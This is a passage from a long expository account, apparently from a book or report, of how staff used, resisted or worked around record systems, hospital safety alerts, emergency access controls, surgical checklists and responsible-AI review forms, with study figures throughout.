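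Alpha had more than 10,000 employees in hundreds of cities. Consultants in different offices often worked on similar problems without sharing what they knew, and the chief information officer hoped Notes would change this. He tried the software for two days, judged it a breakthrough, and had his staff install it as fast as they could, with no pilot. He thought people would find their own uses for Notes once enough of them had it.

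Orlikowski followed one large office for five months in 1991, starting before Notes arrived. She drew on 91 interviews, 59 with consultants and their support staff and 32 with technology staff. Some consultants had learned of the purchase from the *Wall Street Journal*. One asked whether Notes was a new version of 1-2-3, Lotus's spreadsheet program. For training, consultants got a video and a workbook, or up to four hours in a classroom. The training covered how to send mail, edit text and browse a database, but not how a team might use Notes on a consulting job. Most of those who used Notes treated it as a quicker way to send memos and files.

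Better training might have helped these people, but it would not have changed how Alpha judged them. The firm expected consultants to bill nearly all their hours to clients, and this counted heavily in appraisals. Time spent on Notes could not be billed. A consultant who spent half an hour a week writing up what she had learned would have had to justify about 25 unbilled hours a year to her manager or do the work in her evenings.

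Alpha also had an "up or out" career structure, in which consultants either won promotion or left. Some consultants didn't want to write in a shared database because they understood what it was for. One was trying to develop an area of expertise that would stand out, and expected a colleague to get the credit if the two of them shared it. Another said that putting such knowledge into a database meant losing power.

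Others worried about being wrong in public. A consultant advising a colleague by telephone could explain when the advice applied, but a stranger in another city might rely on a written note long after it was out of date. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993), a further analysis of the Alpha interviews, quotes one user who wondered whether a court could demand the databases in a malpractice suit. The office had set no rules about who could read an entry or who was responsible for mistakes in it. The chief information officer saw no need for new rules, since the firm already had standards for confidentiality and checking its work.

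Orlikowski and Gash also found that the technology staff and the consultants judged Notes by different standards. The technology staff pointed to its 6,000 users, 100 servers and about 200 databases, while consultants asked whether it had brought in fees or reduced their workload. The number of users was a poor measure of how much expertise they shared, since a consultant who only read email would still count as a user.

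The accountancy firm Price Waterhouse had about 17,000 people on Notes and was also using it mainly for mundane tasks. According to Peters (1993), in *Topping up the well of knowledge*, its technology director, Sheldon Laube, thought the problem was whether staff would find it worth their time to enter information for others on the chance that they would later find something useful themselves. This is Grudin's work-benefit gap, with any benefit to the contributor also delayed. Laube had settled for simpler uses, such as a banking consultant in Washington passing regulatory gossip to 200 colleagues, who could raise it with their clients at once. The consultancy McKinsey was slowly trying to make contributions to its shared knowledge count in appraisals, but Peters gives no results.

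The technology staff at Alpha did share what they knew, using Notes databases to exchange solutions to hardware faults, viruses and other technical problems. They did not bill clients and were not part of the consultants' competition for promotion, which fits the view that Alpha's incentives were holding the consultants back. But they also knew the software much better, and a fix for a broken printer may be easier to write down than advice to a client.

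### Zeta: a log that its keepers needed

Zeta had about 1,000 employees. Its support department, which answered telephone questions about the company's data-analysis software, had grown from 10 specialists in 1990 to 50. Customers built their own applications on top of the software, so a problem typically took several hours of research.

In 1992 a developer designed the new call-tracking system with one of the support managers and several specialists. One group of specialists tried it from July to September and a second group from September to December. Zeta adopted it only after both trials. In the second half of 1994, Orlikowski interviewed 37 people at Zeta, including 20 specialists, and sat with specialists as they took calls.

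Records in the old database typically described the problem briefly and gave a line or two on the solution. One from December 1994 in the new system covers five days of work on a question about setting up a data sample. The specialist who took the call noted that a colleague had seen the issue before and would get back to her. Three days later the customer called again, and another colleague asked a third to take over. He searched the database, found nothing for that version of the software, and wrote that he would ask somebody else. The next day she entered the answer and added that she had not been able to reach the customer, and that anyone could pass it on if he called back.

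Specialists had several such cases open at once and used the notes to remember what they had already tried. One of them, searching for an error message, found a past case that matched it exactly, but the record was no help. Annoyed, she looked up who had written it and found that she had. Her colleagues retold the story as a lesson in keeping good notes. At Zeta, the next person to need a poor entry might well be the one who wrote it, while at Alpha that person would more likely have been a stranger in another office. A developer returning to a coding agent's half-finished task after a weekend could likewise use the agent's log to see what had already been tried.

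The database grew from about 4,000 records in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later. No one measured how many calls could be resolved by searching it alone, but staff estimated 35 to 75 percent, depending on the product and the difficulty of the problem.

Specialists at Zeta could still have searched other people's records while writing poor ones themselves, the dilemma Connolly and colleagues described, but several things made this harder. Each record carried its author's code, and specialists learned whose entries to trust. Senior specialists corrected the records of newer staff, and one senior specialist in each group checked open calls and asked for updates. Specialists also used the records to hand calls to each other.

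Specialists also valued the log when customers complained. If a customer claimed that nobody had called back, they could look up the dates when somebody had. One specialist described this as protecting themselves. Managers used the log in the same way. They also used its figures to show that they needed more people, which had been hard to prove while half the calls were missing from the old database. And they could give somebody with too many open calls some time off the telephone.

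The effect on productivity is less certain. One manager said that monthly calls had risen from 500 or 600 to about 1,200 in a year, though the staff had not doubled. Specialists were closing half their calls within a day, but the same manager didn't know what the figure had been before. The clearest gain was in training. Senior specialists turned old cases into practice problems, and new staff began taking customers' calls after five or six weeks instead of eight.

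### What the log cost

Once specialists were recording how they worked, managers began to judge them on it. Appraisals covered how well specialists documented their cases, including whether a colleague could reuse the solution or take over the case when they were away. Managers also read open cases to see how a specialist was reasoning, where they looked for help and how much help they gave others. In the December case, the specialist who took over wrote that he was not sure the customer's request was possible. His colleagues needed to know that, but a manager could have read it as a weakness.

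A few specialists felt they were "under the microscope". One worried that managers would start judging specialists by how many calls they took or how fast they got rid of callers. Another resented managers' comments on busy days, though the comments seemed reasonable later at home. Specialists also compared themselves with one another. One who had closed two calls and still had twelve open wondered what had gone wrong that day, without considering that some calls were harder than others.

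Most specialists accepted the monitoring, and some liked it. One called the database "my brag record" because it held more of that specialist's calls than anyone else's. Orlikowski attributed this partly to a cooperative department and partly to managers who had mostly used the numbers to support their staff. She expected the same system to cause serious concern in a more competitive or controlling workplace.

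Specialists also censored what they wrote. Some of this care improved the record, since a vague note was no use to the next person. But one specialist described being "very guarded", and another left out sarcastic remarks because their target might read them months later. That omission was harmless, but the log would be much worse if specialists also left out their doubts and mistakes. The study doesn't settle whether they did, because it did not compare the entries with what had happened on the calls. Specialists worried about colleagues and other departments reading the log, as well as managers, so hiding it from managers would have removed only some of the pressure.

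The support managers had their own worries about other departments, which wanted access. They feared that outside readers would blame specialists for unfinished work and that sales staff would treat tentative answers as certain, so they gave access only to individuals they trusted. When a regional office asked for access to see what its customers were calling about, one manager instead spent 20 minutes a week preparing a summary. The user guide warned in red that anyone who used the system in a way that harmed the support department would lose access immediately.

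Specialists came to depend on the database. When the server that held the past cases failed for two days, some newer specialists did not know how to proceed. This surprised their older colleagues, who suggested opening a manual. Senior specialists also noticed people passing on old answers without testing them, which could spread a mistake from one customer to the next. Some specialists missed talking to their colleagues, and one had gone two or three days without speaking to any of them.

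Product developers resisted the system most. In 1994 Zeta linked it to new databases for tracking bugs, so that a specialist could report a fault with a click and follow the repair. Specialists, product managers and testers liked this, but the developers did not, even though members of their department had helped design the prototype and Zeta had run a four-month pilot. They saw tracking bugs as a distraction from building the product, and their deadlines left little time to learn a new system. They also thought their old database was better for searching and producing charts.

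People could also use the bug records to blame one another. One manager said that discussions used to be about whether a product was ready to ship, but were now about whether the testers or the developers were working fast enough. But the developers conceded that they had become more careful about documenting their changes.

### How much two firms can show

Alpha and Zeta differed in many ways. Alpha wanted consultants to write up their expertise on top of their client work, while Zeta's specialists were recording the work itself. Alpha's consultants competed for promotion, while Zeta's specialists worked as a team and were appraised partly on their records. Zeta was also studied at a more favourable time. Orlikowski saw only the first few months at Alpha and cautioned that habits there might change, whereas Zeta had been using its system for two years and earlier researchers had already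 judged the pilots a success. In *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski, 2025), she recalled that little had changed at Alpha, but gave no later evidence.

Comparing the two firms therefore can't show how much the pilots, the training or the culture contributed. Comparing groups within the same firm is more useful. Zeta's developers had a pilot and a say in the design and still resisted, so these were not enough to win them over. The support specialists logged their own cases every day and planned to clean up selected records and publish them for customers, but the plan stalled because nobody had time. Even in a cooperative department, they put off writing that would mainly help strangers.

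Olesen and Myers (1999), in *Trying to improve communication and collaboration with information technology*, describe another Notes project, which failed despite strong support from senior managers and a real need for change because institutional forces kept people's work habits in place. Vandenbosch and Ginzberg (1996), in *Lotus Notes and Collaboration*, found that staff at a large American insurer were pleased with Notes but saw no evidence that they collaborated more, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a tool has achieved its purpose. Karsten, in *Collaboration and collaborative information technologies*, reviewed 18 cases and found use ranging from cautious to extensive, which suggests that Alpha and Zeta were not unusual in getting such different results from the same software.

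*Boundless and Bounded Interactions in the Knowledge Work Process* (Hayes, 2000) describes the closest parallel to Zeta, drawing on 53 interviews at a company selling medicines in Britain. The company's most widely used Notes database held details of its contacts with doctors. Staff read it before visiting a doctor and afterwards added anything that colleagues might need. The company had kept such records, on paper or electronically, since the early 1970s. Zeta had also recorded calls, though badly, before it bought Notes. Both systems improved a record that people already had some reason to keep, much as The Coordinator's successors did for Winograd's engineers. Alpha, by contrast, was asking its consultants to start a new one.

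## Hospitals: barcode scanning, alerts, emergency access and checklists

The office studies describe in detail how people got round a system, but rarely report how often they did. Hospitals have better data on frequency because their software logs scans, warnings and overrides, and researchers have also watched staff in wards and operating theatres and counted what they did. Hospital staff also have a strong reason to want these tools to work, since nurses don't want to give patients the wrong drug.

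### Barcodes on wristbands and medicines

When a nurse gives a patient the wrong medicine, there is seldom anyone else to catch the mistake. Many hospitals therefore have nurses scan a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband. If the medicine or the patient doesn't match the order, the computer displays or sounds an alert. The alert works as an approval gate, but the nurse it stops can override it by giving a reason instead of correcting the problem.

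For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed 29 of them, sat in on staff meetings, and analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals. In that month, nurses recorded giving medicines 307,698 times. They overrode the medicine check 31,772 times, or 10.3 percent, and the patient identity check in 4.2 percent of cases. An override could mean that the nurse had dismissed a warning about a mismatch or that the barcode would not scan.

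For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides (24,620), the nurse recorded only that the barcode would not scan. Anyone trying to fix the problem could not tell from this whether to replace the label or the scanner.

The override logs captured only the departures from procedure that nurses declared. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround, some of which produced records that showed no departure from procedure. Nurses copied patients' wristband barcodes and stuck the copies on carts, doorjambs and clipboards, or wore them on their belts. The system accepted a scan of a copy, but the scan did not show that the nurse was beside the right patient. When a dose needed several packets, some nurses scanned one packet repeatedly, so the system could not detect a different drug in one of the others. High-risk medicines needed confirmation from a second nurse, who sometimes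 gave it without looking.

The 10.3 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often nurses worked around the system, because it leaves out the copied wristbands and includes many cases in which the nurse had little choice.

Many of the 31 probable causes were outside the nurses' control. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so a nurse at the bedside could not see an alert on the screen in the corridor. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. A pharmacy might supply morphine in 10 mg syringes for a 4 mg order, and recording the smaller dose took extra steps. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Nurses had every reason to want the right patient to get the right drug, but decisions made in purchasing and the pharmacy gave them extra work. Koppel and colleagues doubted that repeating the rules or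 adding more would help. Fixing the equipment was more promising, and one hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines.

The scanners also caught mistakes. In the year to May 2007, 23,828 alerts at the four hospitals apparently led nurses to switch to a different medicine or patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides of both kinds in the month Koppel and colleagues analysed. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but nurses seem to have overridden the system about 19 times for every mismatch they corrected. A hospital that abandoned scanning because of its override rate would have lost those corrections. The study doesn't show how many overrides involved real mismatches, so nobody can calculate what share of mismatches nurses corrected.

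In a later study in Norway, Mulac and colleagues (2021) watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines to 213 patients and saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. That share is far higher than the American override rate, partly because an observer can see workarounds that a log records as normal scans.

### Prescribing alerts

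Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly, but doctors override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90 percent. Rates were high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

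An override rate does not show whether doctors are missing anything important. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 alerts, ten of which point to a real danger. Doctors at the first hospital heed those ten and override the rest. Doctors at the second heed ten false alarms and override the rest, including all ten alerts that point to a real danger. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90 percent, but the share of real dangers caught is 100 percent at the first and zero at the second.

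Someone has to review the patients' charts to tell such hospitals apart. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors judge the overrides against clinical guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent across the studies. Reviewers approved of 63.4 to 100 percent of overrides for allergy warnings, and zero to 95 percent for drug interaction warnings. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues approved of 82 percent of the interaction overrides they examined, while Rehr and colleagues approved of none.

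In studies where two reviewers judged the same overrides, they mostly agreed, so careless judging is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The hospitals may have used different alerts, or the researchers may have used different standards. It is wrong to assume either that most overrides are mistakes or that they are harmless. All five studies in the review that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in harmful drug effects.

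The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are of limited help. One of the most common is "will monitor", which reviewers could accept if the guidelines recommended monitoring, but the entry doesn't show whether anybody did it. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such reasons revealed little about alert fatigue. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons on offer at ten American sites. One site offered three and another offered 100, and many of the reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A busy doctor may well choose whichever reason closes the alert fastest.

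*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that even correct overrides can do harm, because after enough false alarms doctors can start overriding out of habit and miss the alerts that matter. Since most allergy overrides are justified, the alerts are more at fault than the doctors. Developers who approve an AI agent's commands all day risk forming the same habit.

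Doctors accept some alerts more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about certain common painkillers, based on genes that can affect how a patient's body processes them. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. The rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent each year from 2020 to 2024, so there was little sign that doctors were growing tired of the alerts. They accepted 96 percent (912 of 949) when the patient had not taken a drug of this type before, but only 40 percent when the patient had. Doctors seem to have heeded the warnings when this type of drug was new to the patient, and otherwise to have relied on the patient's history.

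There is less evidence on whether the alerts make patients safer. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

### Emergency access to patient records

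Hospitals have to keep patient records private without delaying treatment. Many use role-based access, in which a person's job determines which records they can open. This can block a specialist who gets an urgent call about a patient on another ward. Hospitals therefore let staff bypass the block, often after giving a reason, and check the log later for misuse. This works only if bypasses are rare enough for someone to check.

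*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital whose electronic records system made extensive use of exceptions that let staff bypass access controls. It found that staff used them too often, and too widely across the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. The log recorded in detail who had bypassed the controls, but it was so large, and most of the reasons so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible.

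*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, similarly concluded that a full audit would be unfeasible in large hospitals and that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job. If staff bypassed the controls 5,000 times a day and a reviewer needed five minutes to decide whether each bypass was justified, checking them all would take more than 400 hours of work for every day of entries. A 3 percent sample would still take over 12 hours, and would probably miss an employee who had looked up a neighbour once.

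Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to record why they used emergency access, and the organization to follow up each incident as a departure from normal procedure. A hospital can collect the reasons with a box that staff must fill in, but following up every incident is impractical if staff bypass the controls as part of routine care.

Staff needed the records to treat patients, so they could hardly solve this by leaving them closed. Stricter demands for reasons would add to their work and help little, because the auditor had no time to read them. A better approach is to give staff ordinary access for needs that the hospital can predict, so that the remaining exceptions are few enough to investigate. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, aimed to base access rules on what healthcare requires. The Norwegian simulation study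 compared role-based access with a system based on decisions about a patient's care. According to the study, the change should make auditing easier and save staff much of the time they spent unblocking records.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and discuss what might go wrong. The checklist requires little equipment, and its early results were very good.

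Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

Along with the checklist, each hospital had a local investigator to lead the project, support from its administration, and a full-time data collector. The researchers told the local leaders where their hospital was falling short, and the hospitals trained staff and adapted the checklist to their own routines. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics before surgery. Across all eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56 to 83 percent.

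Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety measures, such as counting the sponges after an operation. Teams carried out all six for 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist and 56.7 percent afterwards. These measures don't fully explain the results. At one hospital, teams completed all six for 94 percent of patients both before and after the checklist, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams did them.

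Some of the improvement may also have come from people doing better because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not explain the results, but the teams knew about the project even when nobody was watching.

A much larger test took place in Ontario, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to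 3.82 percent. No single hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The best estimate was a 9 percent fall in the odds of death, and the data were compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. If the drop from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months across the province. But the data rule out an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues reported. The complication figures are less reliable because they came from administrative records, which can miss complications that a researcher would find in patients' charts.

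One explanation is poor implementation. Ontario did not require formal team training, and Urbach told HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* that it might have been a mistake to mandate the checklist without getting hospitals to support it. The study gives this explanation only limited support. Urbach and colleagues assumed that hospitals which adopted the checklist early were more enthusiastic, but those hospitals did no better than the others. Nearly all the hospitals had also made a special effort to introduce it, such as an educational programme. The earlier studies may have overstated the benefit, since they too compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, without random assignment, and journals are more likely to publish successes.

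### Reported and observed completion

It is hard to establish whether Ontario's surgical teams used the checklist properly, because the province relied on the hospitals' own figures. Hospitals typically had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decide whether the team had completed the checklist for each operation. After June 2010, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98 percent. In an editorial on the study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health was sceptical of such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

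The eight hospitals with the large improvement recorded all six safety measures for only 56.7 percent of patients. Ontario reported nearly perfect compliance but had no clear improvement. The figures measure different things, since an Ontario team could go through the checklist and still leave out a safety step. Comparing the programmes by these figures would have wrongly suggested that Ontario's worked better.

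Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, compared reported checklist completion with what observers saw at a children's hospital. Teams often failed to carry out individual items, and the researchers blamed how the hospital had introduced the checklist and spread it among staff. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observers watched 484 checks before children's operations and counted an item only if somebody said it aloud. Teams fully completed 41 percent of the checklists. A coordinator ticking one box per operation could have recorded many of the incomplete ones as done.

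Patients do better when teams fully complete the checklist, but completion may not be the cause. Urbach and colleagues cite a study by van Klei and colleagues of a Dutch hospital, where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death were 77 percent lower than before for patients with a complete checklist, and no lower for the rest. Teams may have skipped items because a patient was already in danger, and Urbach and colleagues thought this probably explained much of the higher risk among patients without a complete checklist.

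Hospitals can get teams to complete more checklist items. Jain and colleagues describe a hospital that made named team members responsible for each item, trained them, added a memory aid and revised the checklist after feedback. Observed completion rose from 27 to 77 percent. In the study of children's operations, teams typically covered five of the six items that parents could help with when a parent was present, and two when no parent was. More checking does not always wear people out. *No signs of check-list fatigue* found that when surgical teams in three Swiss hospitals added a second briefing during operations, the quality of the first one improved.

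Even a check that everyone carries out can miss the error it is meant to catch. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a hospital that introduced a "knife check", a last confirmation before the first incision, to prevent surgeons from operating on the wrong side of the head. The hospital recorded no such errors in the first year. Eighteen months after the check began, a patient came in to have a tumour removed from the left side. A trainee surgeon positioned the head for an operation on the right, and the consultant in charge did not notice. In the knife check that followed, the anaesthetist, the nurse and the trainee agreed that the operation was on the left and that they had prepared the left side, but the trainee then cut into the right.

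In the neurosurgery case, the consultant came back, looked at the scans and stopped the operation before anyone had opened the skull. An audit of completed checks would still have counted the team's check as a success. A seeded test, which plants errors deliberately, can show how often teams miss them. *Surgical safety checklist* (Tartaglia and Matos, 2022) discusses one such test of the check before children's operations and cites it as evidence that poor implementation reduces the checklist's benefits.

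## Responsible-AI forms and reviews inside technology companies

Technology companies use the term responsible AI for their work looking for harms an AI system could cause, such as unfair treatment, loss of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Much of it is paperwork that developers complete before a release. The forms resemble surgical checklists, but the people at risk are not in the room, and the harms may come months later to people the developers will never meet.

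### The forms and the route through them

In an impact assessment, a team describes its system, the people it could affect and how it might harm them. A model card is a short document for whoever uses the model next, covering what the model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Teams use checklists to remember steps such as testing for bias. Review boards, made up of people from outside the team, look at riskier projects.

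Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how forms and reviews fit together at the company. Suppose a team wants to release a tool that ranks job applicants. An employee answers a few factual questions about the tool, and software uses the answers to pick the requirements it has to meet. The team then identifies the risks, tests for them and adds safeguards. Microsoft also classes the tool as a "sensitive use" because it could affect people's life opportunities. Systems that could cause serious injury or restrict human rights are sensitive uses too. For all of these, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the team has to notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and take extra steps. Reviewers check before release that the team has dealt with the risks.

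From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses for review. The company also reports that 99 percent of employees have completed its latest business conduct training, which covers responsible AI. These figures don't show how many harms the reviewers found or how many releases they changed.

Model cards are easier to judge from outside because developers publish many of them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that developers mostly describe the model, its training data and its intended use, and say much less about its limitations or how they evaluated it. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten cards and three earlier quantitative studies with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines,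 and found that developers concentrated on what their models could do and how reliable they were, but overlooked fairness, explainability and user autonomy.

Many models lack full documentation, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) looks at having a language model write model cards. This could fill many of the gaps with little effort. But model cards are partly meant to make a team think about how its model could fail, and a team that generates its card automatically can skip that thinking.

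### What data scientists did with the templates

The best close-up account of these forms in use is *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; "RAI" is short for responsible AI). In 2023 the researchers studied a technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices. They spent about 22 hours observing governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions, and interviewing two members of the governance team and three data scientists. They had planned to improve the organization's templates, checklists and audits, but came to think that better templates would not help much because the data scientists saw no reason to use them.

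One data scientist filling in a template for a system's design skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part on tracing data sources, which she needed for her own task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if somebody made her. Another team filled in its templates after the work was over, solely to show clients that it had complied. The governance team was invited to the project meetings, but responsible AI came up just once, in passing.

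When Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. It mostly presents unfair AI as a matter of race and gender, so people whose systems involve neither conclude that they have nothing to worry about, and overlook privacy and safety as well. This explanation is a guess, and the data scientists also had client deadlines to meet. The governance team had coached people, explained the aims, provided training and followed up on progress, so lack of support was not the reason.

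The templates the team completed for its clients were after-the-fact records, like PF2's entries at the northern print sites. An impact assessment is supposed to influence the design, which it can't do once the system is finished.

The researchers observed one organization, mostly in meetings, and relied on notes because they could not record. Developers may have discussed these risks elsewhere. The study is good evidence of how people can avoid such forms despite a lot of help, but weak evidence of how common this is.

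### Vivid stories about people's own systems

Nahar and colleagues then tried to make the questions harder to dismiss. They built a tool that uses a language model to write short stories about harm that the user's own system could cause. In one story, a company uses AI to decide which elevators to repair first. Because hardly anyone uses the accessibility elevator, the software keeps postponing its repairs until the elevator breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

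To produce stories like this, the tool lists people the system could affect, including unlikely ones, and drafts a story for each combination of person and type of harm. It rewrites the drafts to make them more surprising and concrete, then picks the two most severe. For comparison, the researchers had the model write stories of about the same length from a single prompt. Those stories were also about the user's system but were blander.

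The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning, without mentioning responsible AI, and used a screening survey to avoid recruiting only enthusiasts. Each participant worked through two fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment template for one of their own projects. For each goal, people filling in the template identify who is affected, which groups need special attention and how the system might affect them, or enter "N/A" if they think the goal does not apply.

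Everyone did the first task without stories and the second with either the bland stories or the vivid ones. The average time rose from 7.5 minutes on the first task to 8.3 on the second in the bland group, and from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes in the vivid group. The average number of harms listed fell from 1.46 to 1.31 in the bland group and rose from 1.31 to 2.31 in the vivid group. On the second task, the vivid group also listed an average of 1.38 kinds of harm that they had not listed on the first, compared with 0.31 in the bland group.

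One participant, who worked on AI for writing code, began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the vivid stories, they still found them implausible, but conceded that the system might work worse on code written by people who don't use English. A participant in the other group asked whether they could just copy and paste one of the bland stories into the form.

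Both groups did the task without stories first, so the order of the tasks can't explain the difference between the groups. Some of the extra time went on reading, because participants could ask for more stories. One participant read five stories and spent 31 minutes on the second task, after spending seven on the first. Participants also thought aloud with a researcher present, which probably made them all more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon.

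Whether the extra harms were worth finding is less clear. The researchers counted and sorted them, but a longer list could include unlikely dangers and still miss the most likely one. In a separate test of 240 stories, rated mainly by a language model, 89 percent of the vivid stories were judged relevant to the system, compared with 98 percent of the bland ones. The researchers would have needed systems with known faults to measure the share of faults caught.

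The experiment also doesn't show whether people changed how they work. Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants and nine replied, including six who had read the vivid stories. Those six generally reported real changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or having experts review the data. But people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they reported. Nahar and colleagues suggest putting such stories into checklists and model cards as regular reminders. However, developers may pay much less attention to the tenth alarming story about the same product than to the first, as doctors' responses to repeated drug alerts suggest.

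### What has changed since 2019

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, and three also worked on the study by Nahar and colleagues.

Researchers have found that people in the industry now know much more about responsible AI. Before about 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and any testing was often one motivated employee's project. In 2023, 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020 told a researcher that there had been a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Companies have created specialist jobs, and some have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. In a few studies, good documentation counted towards employees'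 performance targets.

The time, skills and authority available for responsible-AI work have not kept up with its demands. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams often have to fit their tests into the product developers' schedule, which leaves time only for a superficial look. More than 100 studies describe tools or guidance too abstract for daily work. For example, a hospital and a bank may get the same general questions even though they need to look for different harms.

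Lack of knowledge also makes gaming easier. In one of the studies, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. These measures test for different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. A reviewer who sees only the favourable results is unlikely to notice that the model does badly on other measures.

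Some researchers want companies to set up algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. A board can't serve as an approval gate if it can comment on a product but not delay it.

The evidence for the improvements also relies mostly on interviews. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed and questioned people as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments. People can explain in an interview why they resent a form, but their answers are a poor guide to how they fill it in. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues watched in 2023 worked at an organization with specialists, training and templates. An interviewer who spoke only to its governance team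 might have counted it as a success. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues don't know how well the findings apply to generative AI.

### A startup sorts the legal requirements

At the organization Nahar and colleagues studied, a governance team wrote the templates and data scientists were supposed to complete them. Small AI companies in Europe can rarely afford a separate governance team. *Engaged AI Governance* tested an alternative in which developers decided how to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

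*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop held in November 2025 at a startup that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. The company's products are not high-risk under the Act, but management wanted to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers, who was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, had condensed the Act into 14 requirements. Three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner then worked out what each requirement meant for their product, and charted the requirements by how much good each would do and how much work it would take.

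The developers welcomed the requirement to keep logs because they already wanted a way to trace what the AI had done. They had been relying on incomplete descriptions when customers reported errors. Two developers installed a logging tool in about 32 person-hours, and an engineer said they could now see exactly what had happened.

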